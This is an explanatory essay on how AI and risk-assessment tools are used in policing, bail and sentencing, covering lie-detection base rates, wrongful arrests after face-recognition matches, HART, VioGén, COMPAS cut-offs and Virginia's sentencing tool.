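Honest statements change before they reach a judge. Interpreters translate them, lawyers edit them, and software may draft the officer's report. An AI system that analyses the wording for signs of lying may therefore be judging the style of a lawyer or of another AI system.

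### When most speakers are honest

Suppose a detector is right 70% of the time about both liars and honest people, which would be better than most of the results above. If a court uses it on 1,000 speakers, 200 of whom are lying, it flags 140 of the liars and 240 of the 800 honest speakers. About 63% of the 380 people it flags are honest.

In general, if *b* is the share of speakers who lie and *a* is the detector's accuracy for both groups, the share of accusations that are wrong is:

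(1 − *b*)(1 − *a*) ÷ [*ba* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *a*)]

| Accuracy of the detector | Wrong accusations if one in five lies | Wrong accusations if half lie |
|---|---|---|
| 54%, the usual human figure | 77% | 46% |
| 70% | 63% | 30% |
| 90% | 31% | 10% |

The 70% detector still provides some information. A speaker it flags has a 37% chance of lying, compared with 20% for speakers in general, and about 90% of those it clears are honest. An investigator might reasonably use a flag as a reason to look for more evidence, but a judge who took it as proof of lying would be wrong about 63% of the time.

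The judge also needs to know *b*, the share of people who lie, and nobody knows what it is for defendants at bail hearings. It may be much higher than one in five among people who deny the charge, and much lower among witnesses with no stake in the case. Without knowing *b*, the judge can't tell whether an accusation from the detector is probably right, even if its accuracy is known exactly.

### What people do with the accusation

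Loconte and colleagues found that people did not believe an AI lie detector too readily. They asked 373 people recruited online to act as judges. Each read ten short accounts of surgery, car accidents or missed deadlines at work, some true and some containing lies. Each account came with a verdict from a fictitious AI system and a measure of its confidence. The researchers set the system's accuracy at 89% for some participants and 54% for others.

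People relied on the accurate system more than on the poor one, but they resisted accusations from both. On a 100-point scale, they moved verdicts of lying an average of about 19 points towards truthful, but moved verdicts of truth only about 5 points towards lying. They moved further from an accusation when the system was more confident in it. The scale may explain part of this, because an extreme verdict leaves more room to disagree. But the size of the disagreement barely changed when the system was confident that someone was telling the truth, so the scale probably isn't the whole explanation.

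The resistance made people less accurate. The 89% system had an AUC of 0.90 by itself, but the people who used it had an AUC of only 0.76. With the 54% system, people did no better than the system alone. Those who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies departed from its judgments more. Loconte and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere, in which the software alone was right 69% of the time, but accuracy fell to chance when people could adjust or overrule it.

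The researchers suggest that people are reluctant to call someone a liar because a false accusation has a social cost. Judges may feel this less, since deciding between conflicting accounts is part of their job. In a 2024 experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, participants who chose to see an algorithm's verdict were more likely to follow its accusations than those who were shown it regardless. A judge who requests a credibility report may also be more likely to follow its accusations.

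It would make sense to follow a detector that really was 89% accurate. No detector has been shown to be that accurate across different settings, so reluctance to follow one, though a mistake in the experiment, might protect defendants in a real court.

### Polygraphs, courts and demeanour

American courts have distrusted lie-detecting machines for about a century. The leading Supreme Court case is *United States v. Scheffer*, from 1998. Edward Scheffer, an airman working as a drug informant for the Air Force, failed a urine test for methamphetamine, but a polygraph examiner had found no sign of deception when he denied using drugs. Scheffer wanted to use the polygraph result in his defence, but military rules banned all such evidence.

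The court upheld the ban by eight votes to one, mainly because scientists didn't agree on whether the polygraph was reliable. Four of the justices added that deciding whom to believe is the jury's job, and that jurors might give an expert with a machine too much weight. Four others agreed with the result but didn't join that part of the opinion. The argument about reliability applies just as well to AI lie detectors today. Markowitz and Levine conclude that AI isn't ready to detect lies in forensic work.

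*Scheffer* allows courts to ban polygraph evidence but doesn't require them to. Many states exclude it, some admit it if both sides agree, and New Mexico admits it more freely. *Scheffer* also concerned a trial, whereas the federal rules of evidence mostly don't apply to bail hearings or sentencing, so a judge there might see material that a jury never would.

Critics of the courts' position can reply that judges aren't good lie detectors either. Judges and jurors watch a witness's manner, expression and tone, and appeal courts often defer to a trial judge because he saw the witness. But research on signs of lying gives little reason to think that watching someone helps much. Baldivas and colleagues cite studies in which jurors' views of credibility varied with the defendant's race, gender or social status. It seems inconsistent to exclude a detector that is right 60% of the time as unreliable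 but let a judge rely on an impression that may be right 54% of the time.

The reply supports giving demeanour less weight, but it does little to justify admitting the machine. Judges can also test what someone says without relying on demeanour. A judge can ask the neighbour how far away she was standing, or let the defence lawyer ask. Loconte and colleagues report that people are right around 70% of the time when they use tested methods, such as interviewing techniques that make strategic use of the evidence. Short bail hearings leave little time for this, and where judges decide from a file alone, as in the Utah counties, they have no demeanour to read and nobody to question.

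A judge who believes she has a special talent for spotting liars can rarely check whether she does, because she hardly ever learns afterwards who lied to her. Constâncio and colleagues mention a small number of people, whom researchers have called "wizards", who spot lies with accuracy above 90%. But if researchers test enough people on a short series of statements, a few will score that well by luck.

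## Should AI advise police on whom to arrest?

The officer who finds the man with the laptop bag must decide whether to believe him about his cousin long before any judge does. To arrest him, she needs probable cause, which the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Gerstein v. Pugh* (1975) has to come from the facts and circumstances of the case. A risk score can't supply such facts, because it only describes how people with similar records tend to behave.

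Suppose 2,000 men in her city would get the highest PSA score for a new arrest, and she somehow knew one of them had broken the window. If she chose a man by score alone, she would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of being right. The broken glass, the late hour and a bag that isn't his are much stronger evidence, and they would be just as strong if he had no record.

His record could still matter a little. If two men were standing beside the car and one had three convictions for breaking into cars, an officer might sensibly question that man first, and American courts let police consider a known record together with other evidence. But the officer can look up the convictions without the score. The score also goes up for missed court dates, which have nothing to do with who broke a window.

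A police officer deciding whether to arrest someone, unlike a bail judge, is asking about something that has already happened, so a doorbell video or a call to a witness may settle the question. Software that helps the officer find such evidence is much easier to defend than software that estimates what sort of person the suspect is. The EU bans predictions of crime based solely on profiling.

### When a judge reviews the arrest

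If an officer arrests someone without a warrant, no judge reviews her reasons until the person is in custody. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted this in *Gerstein v. Pugh* as a practical compromise, because requiring a judge's approval before every arrest would hamper the police too much. In Florida, where the case began, people charged by a prosecutor could spend a month or more in jail before a judge checked the evidence. The court ruled that the prosecutor's opinion wasn't enough to hold them, but that the judge could review the evidence without a hearing at which the defence could question witnesses. In *County of Riverside v. McLaughlin* (1991), the court ruled that this review must usually take place within 48 hours of arrest, including weekends.

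If police arrest someone without a warrant, bad advice from software could put that person in jail for two days before anyone outside the police reviews the case. Police can instead apply for a warrant, so that a judge reviews the evidence before the arrest. But police had a warrant in most of the well-known wrongful arrests that followed a face-recognition search.

### Robert Williams and the stolen watches

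Face-recognition software compares a picture of an unknown person with a database of photos and lists the most similar faces. In 2018 a shoplifter stole several watches from a shop in Detroit. Detectives took a blurry still from the security video, and the Michigan State Police ran it through the software, which returned an old driving licence photo of Robert Williams as a possible match. The American Civil Liberties Union, which represented Williams, says in *Williams v. City of Detroit* that he was nowhere near the shop at the time.

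The detectives put Williams's photo in a lineup and showed it to a security contractor, who picked him out. She hadn't been in the shop that day and had only watched the same poor video. A detective then applied for an arrest warrant, leaving out information that would have warned the magistrate the search and the lineup were both unreliable. In January 2020 police arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for thirty hours.

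The case against him had passed checks by the software, a witness and a magistrate, but all three depended on the same blurry picture. The witness, a contractor, most obviously failed as a check because she could only repeat the comparison the software had already made.

Even a real eyewitness would have been a weaker check than it seems. Suppose software searches 20 million photos, and one stranger in a million looks as much like the blurry picture as the thief does. The software will find about 20 such strangers. If police put one of them in a lineup with people chosen in the ordinary way, he will probably look more like the thief than anyone else there, and an honest witness may well pick him.

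Detroit paid Williams $300,000, as ABC News reported in *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*, and settled without admitting liability. The new police rules are attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). Detroit police may now use face recognition only when investigating serious violent crimes and home invasions, a limit that would have ruled out the search that led to Williams. Two examiners and a supervisor must approve any match. Most importantly, detectives can't seek a warrant based only on a match and a lineup. They need other reliable evidence, such as phone location data or DNA, and they can't hold a lineup until they have an independent reason to suspect the person. The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028.

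### Later arrests in other states

Detroit's rules don't bind anyone else, and similar arrests have continued. Prosecutors dropped the charges in all three cases below, but most of the details come from lawsuits and haven't been tested at trial.

| Person and date of arrest | How police used the match | What pointed the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Dillon, Florida, August 2024 | Showed his photo to a restaurant employee, who picked him out of a lineup | He lived 300 miles away, and the restaurant's manager recognised the culprit as a regular customer |
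| Alain Vizcay Osorio, for a Kentucky case, January 2025 | Compared his mugshot with bank video and obtained a warrant | He was at work in Nebraska, and his head shape and haircut were different |
| Angela Lipps, for a North Dakota case, July 2025 | Presented the match as a positive identification | Her records placed her in Tennessee, and she had a neck tattoo that the culprit lacked |

Police accused Dillon of trying to lure a child out of a McDonald's. The software worked from a grainy picture of a partly shadowed face because the officer had photographed the restaurant's video screen with his phone, according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026). The police report gave the match a confidence of 93%, a figure that normally measures how similar two pictures are. The chance that they show the same man also depends on how many people the software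 searched and whether the culprit was among them. If he wasn't in the database, every name the software returns is wrong, a point made in Dillon's lawsuit and quoted in WUWF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026).

The officer also searched a number-plate database and found no sign of Dillon's cars in the area around the time of the crime. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the officer left this out of his warrant application, along with Dillon's denial and the poor quality of the picture. He apparently never asked McDonald's who had placed the mobile order that the culprit was collecting.

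Lipps spent more than five months in jail over a series of bank thefts. Police in neighbouring West Fargo saw the same match and decided not to seek charges because nothing corroborated it, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother in jail for months?* (2026), which draws on a Fox News report. If this is right, the software gave both forces the same bad lead, and the outcomes differed because of how the detectives handled it.

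A facial recognition match can also change how an officer interprets evidence that contradicts it. In 2023, a casino's system in Reno, Nevada, mistook Jason Killinger for a man banned for falling asleep there. Killinger was carrying a valid driving licence with his photo and a different name from the banned man's. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the officer suspected him of conspiring with someone at the state's licensing department and arrested him. The officer has since testified that the arrest should never have happened.

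### What courts have said

In November 2026 federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit against the detective, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). The detective's department already had a rule that a match couldn't establish probable cause without further investigation.

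*Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an article on the Argentine legal news site Diario Judicial, gives the fullest account of the ruling. The detective had told the court only that he found the mugshot using investigative tools and that it matched the video. Meredith compared unquestioning trust in the software to trust in a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy, though he accepted that the software is probably more reliable. He also held that the detective couldn't yet claim qualified immunity, which protects officials from being sued unless they broke clearly established law. At this stage Meredith had to assume that Osorio's allegations were true. The detective denies wrongdoing and may still win the case.

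Porcha Woodruff had less success. She sued a Detroit detective over an arrest that followed another face-recognition search, but after a hearing in April 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan ruled for the detective without a trial. Lawsuits also come too late to be much of a safeguard. By the time Lipps got out of jail, she had lost her home and car.

### How often it goes wrong

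Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, quoted by Attack of the Fanboy, knows of at least 16 wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a face-recognition match. That is a small number compared with the number of searches police run. Middleburg Heights, an Ohio suburb of 15,000 people, ran 1,377 in 2025, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Northeast Ohio police lean more on facial recognition technology*.

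But nobody can work out an error rate from these figures, because many searches produce no arrest and several may concern the same case. The 16 also include only people who found out about the match and made their case public. A poor defendant without a good alibi might plead guilty to a minor theft and never learn that a software match had led police to him.

The police have a reasonable case for using the software to get leads. The Middleburg Heights police chief says that identifications that used to take weeks or months now take minutes, and that some suspects would never have been identified without it. In one case, officers used a match to identify a suspected shoplifter and arrested him two weeks later, after he allegedly returned to the same shop in the same clothes. Eyewitnesses and detectives also make mistakes without software. The wrongful arrests are a good argument against treating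 a match as evidence of guilt, but a weaker one against using it to decide whom to investigate.

### Durham's HART and suspects already in custody

Risk scores are easier to justify once police have made an arrest on other grounds. Durham Constabulary, in north-east England, used its Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) to help custody officers choose people for Checkpoint, a programme that offered offenders support with problems such as addiction instead of prosecution. It is sensible to consider whether someone will offend again when making that choice.

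Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018), some of whom helped create HART, describe it in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*. The developers trained it on about 104,000 custody records from 2008 to 2012. Like the Pennsylvania parole board's system, it combined the results of many decision trees. It used 34 facts about a suspect, most about his criminal record, to predict whether he would commit a serious offence, a less serious offence or no offence in the next two years. People predicted to commit a less serious offence were eligible for Checkpoint.

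HART's developers thought it worse to miss a future violent offender than to rate a harmless person as high risk, so they built the tool to overestimate risk more often than underestimate it. That choice is understandable, but someone wrongly rated as high risk could lose his chance of avoiding prosecution, and a conviction might then make him look riskier the next time.

HART also used the suspect's postcode, which critics said could penalise people for living in poor or heavily policed areas. In 2018 Big Brother Watch, a British campaign group, reported that Durham had used marketing data from Experian, which sorted households into types with names such as "Asian Heritage". The developers replied that a postcode affected the result only in combination with other facts. This isn't very reassuring, because two suspects who differed only in postcode could still be rated differently. Durham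 planned to remove one of the postcode measures, and has since stopped using HART.

### VioGén and domestic violence

In domestic violence cases, police may have to decide within hours how to protect someone. Spain has used a system called VioGén for this since 2007. When a woman reports abuse by a partner or former partner, an officer fills in a form about things like threats, weapons and jealousy. The software gives her case a risk level, from negligible to extreme, which determines the minimum protection she gets. This can range from occasional phone calls to close police protection. Judges can also use the result when deciding on a restraining order. Whether to arrest the man is a separate decision that depends on the evidence against him.

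Officers can raise VioGén's risk rating but can't lower it. They accept the rating about 95% of the time, according to a New York Times investigation by Satariano and Toll Pifarré (2024), *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her.* The woman in the title, Lobna Hemid, had reported a beating in 2022. VioGén rated her risk as low, and her husband killed her seven weeks later. Officers may accept most ratings because they agree with them, so the 95% figure doesn't prove that they stop thinking. But the main protection against a form that missed something is an officer who has heard a frightened woman's account and can raise her rating, and officers rarely do so.

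The newspaper counted 247 women killed by partners or former partners since 2007 after a VioGén assessment. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk.

The ratings may still be useful, depending on how many of the women assessed have low ratings. If 85% do, and they account for 56% of the killings, then the other 15% account for 44%, and a woman with a higher rating is more than four times as likely to be killed. The ratings would then help in deciding who needs protection most urgently, but most of the women killed would still come from the group that got the least protection. Killings are so rare, about 1 in 3,300 of the women assessed, that even a good tool would miss many of them.

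VioGén's supporters can point out that without a standard form, the questions a woman is asked may depend on which officer is on duty. A form makes it harder for an officer to forget to ask about weapons, and automatic minimum protection means she doesn't have to persuade him that she is in danger. These are good reasons to use the score to set a minimum level of protection, but they don't justify treating a low score as proof that she is safe.

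Language models could add another source of error. According to Calder and colleagues, police in England and Wales could use a model to fill in a domestic abuse risk form from an interview transcript. In the case of the man who threatened his partner in their kitchen, a model might miss the threat and enter "no" where the answer should be "yes", and the officer would see only a lower score.

### What the reviewing judge needs to be told

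A judge can't question a software match that she doesn't know about. *Digital Parallel Construction*, a Criminal Legal News article written from the defence's point of view, gives the example of an affidavit in which officers say they identified a vehicle after a review of footage and "subsequent investigation", without mentioning the software that identified it.

Secrecy can also damage a prosecution. After a killing in Cleveland in 2024, police used face recognition to identify Qeyeon Tolbert. The software returned eight photos, two of them of Tolbert, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*. Police then searched his home and found a gun that they said was the murder weapon. They hadn't mentioned face recognition in their warrant application, and the trial judge excluded the evidence for that reason, according to Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards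 for police use of facial recognition*. Prosecutors appealed.

Detroit's rules are a good model for what to disclose. Each warrant application must include a report with the original probe image, any changes officers made to it, and anything that could make the match less reliable, such as poor light or an awkward angle. The report also lists the date of the matching photo and the number of other photos of the same person in the database. A judge would also want to see the other candidates on the list, the evidence linking the suspect to the crime apart from his face, and any evidence the police found that suggests he is innocent. In Dillon's case, the number-plate search alone might have made a judge hesitate.

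A judge who is given a risk score should know what event it predicts, over what period, how often people with that score have the event, and who or what filled in the answers. But there is a good argument for withholding the score until she has decided whether there was probable cause for the arrest. Where judges decide on probable cause and bail together, as in the four Utah counties, a high score could easily make a weak affidavit look more convincing.

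## What can a risk prediction say about the right bail or sentence?

Suppose a judge knows that a defendant has a 20% chance of missing court. To decide whether to jail him, she also needs to know how much harm a missed date would do, how much of that harm jail would prevent, and how much harm jail would do. Data can help with all of these, but weighing a missed hearing against a month of someone's freedom is a value judgement.

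### When detention is worth its cost

On a simple cost-benefit view, detention is worthwhile when:

risk × share of the harm that detention prevents × cost of the harm > cost of detention

The lowest risk that justifies detention is therefore:

threshold = cost of detention ÷ (share of the harm prevented × cost of the harm)

If the harm is ten times as bad as detention and detention would prevent all of it, the threshold is 10%. If detention would prevent only half the harm, the threshold is 20%. The same 20% risk is well above the threshold in the first case and exactly on it in the second.

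If a harm is less bad than detention, no risk of it is high enough to justify detaining someone. This may well be true of a missed hearing that the court can rebook for the following week, if preventing it means jailing the defendant for a month and he loses his job as a result. A stabbing is so much worse that a small risk might be enough. If a stabbing were fifty times as bad as detention, the threshold would be 2%, but 98 of every 100 people jailed at that level of risk would not have stabbed anyone. A court therefore can't sensibly use the same threshold for missed hearings and violence.

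The threshold for jail also depends on what else the court could do. Suppose text reminders cost almost nothing and halve the risk of missing court, which would lower the man's risk from 20% to 10%. Jail could then prevent only the remaining 10%. So a court that would jail people at a 10% risk if it had no reminders to send should raise its threshold to 20%, measured before the effect of reminders.

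Some people reject this approach because they think someone who is presumed innocent has a right to freedom that the total benefit to other people can't outweigh. They can still use the rule as a minimum test, because it is hard to defend jailing someone when jail is expected to do more harm than good.

### Who sets the values

With the PSA, local officials set these values when they write the decision framework. They rarely have to state them as numbers, but anyone can estimate the numbers by working backwards from the threshold rule. If a county's table starts to recommend cash bail for people with a 20% risk of missing court, and bail prevents half of their missed dates, the county is treating a missed date as ten times as bad as bail, which its officials may not realize.

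Some of a framework's recommendations don't depend on most of the scores. Dane County's table automatically recommended cash bail for anyone with a violence flag, anyone extradited from elsewhere, and anyone facing one of several serious violent charges. The table doesn't show whether this rule reflects a belief about risk or a belief that people accused of serious violence shouldn't go home without paying.

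Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for better rules using 1,891 Dane County cases, 109 of which led to a new arrest for violence. When they gave a violent crime a fairly low weight, they could safely improve the violence flag by applying it to fewer people. When they gave it a high weight, their method kept the existing flag. The data were the same both times, so the choice of rule depended on that weight, which can't be determined from the data. The data were too noisy for them to find a reliable improvement to the county's bail recommendations.

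The labels on COMPAS scores involve value choices. The COMPAS manual leaves courts to decide how much risk is too much, but it labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high, and suggests supervision for people with high scores. The scores also rank a person against a comparison group, such as people in jail or on probation. An 8 therefore doesn't correspond to a particular chance of reoffending, and the same person could get a different score if the court used a different group.

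The choice of cut-off has large effects. The table shows what would have happened to 1,440 of the Broward County defendants if a judge had jailed everyone at or above a given COMPAS score.

| | Jail at 4 or above | Jail at 7 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Jailed, but would not have reoffended within two years | 577 | 239 |
| Released, and reoffended within two years | 73 | 275 |

Lowering the cut-off from 7 to 4 would jail 540 more people, of whom 202 would have reoffended. Even if jail prevented all of that reoffending, the change would be worthwhile only if a new offence did more than about 2.7 times as much harm as jailing someone. The figures also overstate how much reoffending jail before trial could prevent, because they count reoffending over two years and most people don't wait that long for a trial.

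Choosing the cut-off that produces the fewest total errors is also a value choice, because it treats jailing a harmless person as exactly as bad as releasing someone who reoffends. That cut-off would be 9, and some critics therefore regard anything lower as biased against defendants. But a model trained on the same data to minimise errors would have released 61% of the people who reoffended, along with 82% of those who didn't, and many voters would think that too lenient. A better objection is that a private company, rather than a legislature, chose where "high risk" begins, and a judge who sees only the label may not realise that there was a choice.

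### What bail would change

Imai and colleagues point out that a risk score gives no information about what a defendant would do if the judge set cash bail instead of releasing him. They divide defendants into four types by what would happen after each decision.

| Type of defendant | If released without bail | If the judge sets cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No new arrest | No new arrest |
| Preventable | New arrest | No new arrest |
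| Made worse by bail ("backlash") | No new arrest | New arrest |
| Unaffected by bail ("hopeless") | New arrest | New arrest |

Bail reduces crime only in the preventable group, the people who would be arrested again if released without bail but not if bail were set. It might lead someone else to commit a crime, for example if he can't pay, loses his job while in jail and steals after he gets out. An ordinary risk score doesn't separate the preventable group from the hopeless group, who would be arrested again either way, because it predicts only whether someone would be arrested again if released without bail.

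In an invented example, two groups of 100 people each have a 30% risk of a new arrest if released without bail, so a well-calibrated tool would give everyone in both groups the same score. In the first group, bail would prevent 25 of the 30 arrests. In the second, it would prevent five but cause five others, leaving the total at 30. If a new arrest is considered ten times as bad as imposing bail, bail is justified in the first group when the risk is above 12%, but in the second no risk is high enough to justify it.

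Imai and colleagues propose replacing risk scores with "triage scores", which would take account of what happens under each possible decision. They haven't built one for a court to use, and doing so would be hard because the judge either sets bail or doesn't, so nobody can observe how the same person would behave under both decisions. Comparing people who were given cash bail with people who weren't can also mislead. In Utah, those given cash bail were arrested again more often, but this could be because judges set bail for riskier people.

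Researchers can still estimate how good a set of decisions was on average if they know everything that influenced the judges. Imai and colleagues think they know this for the Utah counties, where judges decided from a file that the researchers also had. This is plausible, though a judge might have remembered a defendant from an earlier case.

The approach also allows for regret. Suppose a judge sets bail for two men and neither is arrested again. The first would have stayed out of trouble anyway, but the second wouldn't have. Court records show the same outcome for both, but many people would regard the first man's bail as a worse decision because it achieved nothing. A triage score could count it as worse, but somebody would have to choose more values. If a judge can choose between release, low bail, high bail and detention without bail, a complete list would have 64 values, even if the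 only outcome that matters is whether there is a new arrest. The researchers use a simplified version that adds up separate values for what happened and what would have happened under the other decisions.

### Risk and deserved punishment

By sentencing, the court has found the defendant guilty, and the judge has to consider his crime as well as what he may do next. Courts punish people to give them what they deserve, to deter them and others, to reform them, and to keep dangerous people away from the public. A risk score is mainly relevant to the last of these, though it may also help a probation officer decide who needs treatment.

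Punishing people according to the seriousness of their crime can conflict with preventing future crime. A woman of 60 who killed her violent husband may be very unlikely to offend again, while a young shoplifter with a long record may be very likely to. If sentences depended only on risk, the shoplifter would get the longer one.

The strictest view is that risk should play no part in a sentence. On this view, two burglars who did the same thing and are equally to blame should get the same punishment, and giving one of them more because of a prediction punishes him for something he hasn't done. This objection is particularly strong when the prediction uses facts that involve no wrongdoing, such as being unemployed or unmarried, both of which raised the score in Virginia's original sentencing tool. But prison also protects the public while it lasts. If judges ignore risk completely, some prison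 places will go to people who would have done no further harm, while others who are just as guilty go home and reoffend. Judges who have no score may also guess at risk without admitting it.

A compromise, often called limiting retributivism, holds that desert sets a range of sentences and not an exact number. If a burglary deserves between six months and a year, the judge may give a lower-risk burglar six months and a higher-risk one a year, but no prediction can justify two years. Some people would allow the judge to go below the range for a low-risk person, but never above it. The upper limit protects people from unlimited punishment for what they might do. But setting it depends on knowing what they deserve, and if a legislature sets a range of one to twenty years, risk could determine almost the whole sentence.

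A more limited use of risk is to decide who can safely avoid prison. The Model Penal Code is an influential set of proposals for American criminal law. Its 2017 revision urged courts to use risk assessment to consider reduced or alternative sentences for lower-risk defendants, according to *Assessing Risk* (2019), an article in the journal Judicature. In principle, this leaves nobody worse off, because a defendant with a high score still gets the ordinary sentence. In practice, that depends on how judges treat defendants the tool doesn't recommend for leniency.

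### Virginia's plan to divert a quarter of offenders

Virginia was the first state to build risk assessment into its sentencing guidelines to divert nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, according to *Judging Risk*, an article in the California Law Review. In 1994 the state abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. It needed to free up prison beds, so it set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders and asked a new sentencing commission to design a tool for choosing them.

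The tool went statewide in 2002. It covered people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud who had no violent convictions and for whom the guidelines recommended jail or prison. It predicted whether someone would get a new felony conviction within three years of returning to the community. The commission set the cut-off so that the lowest-scoring 25% would count as low risk, which meant that "low risk" depended on how many people the state wanted to divert rather than on a view about how much risk was acceptable.

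If someone scored below the cut-off, the cover sheet had a tick in a box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", just under the usual sentencing range. The judge could find the exact score on a later page, but the form did not show how likely the person was to be convicted again. Judges were free to ignore the recommendation.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response to the tool. The clearest evidence is in an earlier version of the paper, where Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared people who scored just below the cut-off with otherwise very similar people who scored just above it. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges still diverted only 44% of the people the tool recommended for diversion.

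The tool didn't achieve its aim. The researchers measured how outcomes changed for eligible offenders after the tool was introduced, then subtracted the change for offenders it didn't cover. The article's *Online Appendix* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) estimates that the tool raised the share of offenders locked up by about one percentage point and the share with a new felony conviction within three years by 0.8 points. Both estimates are small enough to be due to chance. The published article reports no detectable gains in public safety or fall in incarceration.

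The most likely reason incarceration didn't fall is that judges also responded when the box was left unticked. They were more lenient towards people with a tick, but they appear to have become harsher towards people without one, including some they might once have given probation, because the form didn't recommend it. The tool was never meant to justify longer sentences for nonviolent offenders.

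This may also explain why another study of the same tool sounds more positive. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports on research into more than 50,000 Virginia convictions. The tool's recommendation made low-risk offenders 16% more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. This doesn't show that the tool reduced the total number of people locked up, because other offenders may have become more likely to be incarcerated.

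Virginia's tool for sex offenders was supposed to work in the opposite direction. A high score raised the top of the recommended sentencing range by 50%, 100% or 300%, so a maximum of ten years could become forty. Anyone who thinks punishment should never exceed what the offender deserves would have to reject the tool or believe that the original maximum was far too low. Stevenson and Doleac report in *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessment at Sentencing* that sentences rose sharply for sexual assault but fell for rape.

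Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends hurts them more than jailing someone who wouldn't have. Under the threshold rule, a judge who worries about her career may count an extra harm from release that the public doesn't bear. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low risk score gives her some protection, because she can point to it if the defendant reoffends. This would explain shorter sentences for rape, although it is a guess based partly on interviews.

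### How well the Virginia tool predicted

The nonviolent tool was also a weak predictor, with an AUC of 0.579. The researchers built a model with more information and a more advanced method, but it reached only 0.591. They think the main reason is that the tool covered people who were fairly alike. Two people convicted of theft are much harder to rank by risk than a 19-year-old drug offender and a 70-year-old leaving prison after forty years.

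For people close to the cut-off, being locked up reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing, according to the 2019 version. Prison therefore doesn't seem to have cancelled out the benefits by making people more likely to offend. So if judges had locked up more of the people who would reoffend and fewer of those who wouldn't, reoffending should have fallen.

In simulations where judges always followed the tool, the same risk predictions led to different falls in incarceration depending on how the policy defined "diversion". The share of offenders locked up would have fallen by about 19 percentage points if every low-risk offender avoided jail and prison, but by about 7 points if those facing prison got a year in jail instead.

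### Youth as danger and as excuse

Judges disagreed with the tool most clearly about young people. In Virginia, being under 30 added 13 points to a person's score, while having been locked up five or more times as an adult added only 9. Age also weighed heavily in the COMPAS scale for violence, where it accounted for roughly 60% of a person's score, according to an analysis by Stevenson and Slobogin reported in San Quentin News' *Risk assessment tools designed against youth offenders*.

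Young people are more likely to reoffend, so it makes sense for a risk score to add points for youth. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because young people are more impulsive, more easily led and still growing up. The same fact can therefore raise a person's risk score and reduce the punishment they deserve. A judge who doesn't know how much of a high score comes from age could easily mistake youth for bad character.

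Virginia's judges mostly remained lenient toward young offenders. Offenders under 23 got sentences about 23% shorter than those of older offenders with the same judge, risk score and recommended sentence. In the 2019 version, the tool still raised young offenders' chance of being locked up by 4 percentage points relative to older people. If judges had always followed the tool, the increase would have been about 15 points.

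Stevenson and Doleac take this as a sign that judges had aims besides preventing crime, though the data can't rule out that some judges underestimated how often young people reoffend. If the judges did have other aims, some of their apparent mistakes are disagreements about values, and research that counts them as mistakes exaggerates how much a tool could improve decisions. This might also apply to the New York bail simulation, although the law there required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court.

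Some departures from the tool look less principled. Black offenders got sentences about 12% longer than other offenders with the same risk score, recommended sentence and judge. The researchers found no sign that the tool changed racial disparities statewide, but in the courts that seemed to respond to it most, sentences for Black offenders rose by about 17% relative to those for white offenders.

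A state could remove age from the formula, but the tool would then predict less well and underestimate the risk from many young people. Or the state could keep age and show the judge how many points it added. Even then, a high score would be a weak reason for a long sentence and a better one for close supervision now. Virginia's tool predicted only the next three years, and many young offenders grow out of crime. A 20-year-old who gets fifteen years will spend much of that time in prison at an age when he would probably have been much less dangerous anyway.

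## What do judges do when they are shown a recommendation?

Virginia's judges diverted fewer than half of the people their sentencing tool recommended for diversion, so they didn't treat the recommendation as an order. Many critics of risk instruments fear that judges will show what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available information shows it to be wrong. Supporters of the instruments worry that judges will barely consider the recommendation and will decide cases as they did before.

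Counting how often judges agree with the advice doesn't show which fear is right. When a tool recommends releasing a first-time shoplifter and the judge releases her, the judge would probably have released her anyway. To measure the tool's influence, researchers need to know what judges do in similar cases without the advice. To detect automation bias, they also need cases in which the advice is wrong.

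### Kentucky's advice to release

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976, according to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. By spring 2011 the state was using a twelve-question checklist. A court employee interviewed the arrested person, added up the points and phoned a judge within 24 hours of booking. The employee described the person and the alleged offence, and sometimes said whether the risk was low, moderate or high. The judge decided within a few minutes.

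Under this checklist, the man with the laptop bag would get 7 points for his pending charge, 2 for the missed court date and 2 for the misdemeanor conviction, for a total of 11. That would make him a moderate risk (the range was 6 to 13). If the employee couldn't verify that he had lived locally for the past year, he would get 2 more points and still be a moderate risk. If she also couldn't verify that he had enough to live on, he would reach 14 and become a high risk.

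In June 2011 a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, and made no recommendation for people at high risk. The scoring stayed the same. A judge who disagreed with a recommendation only had to give a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

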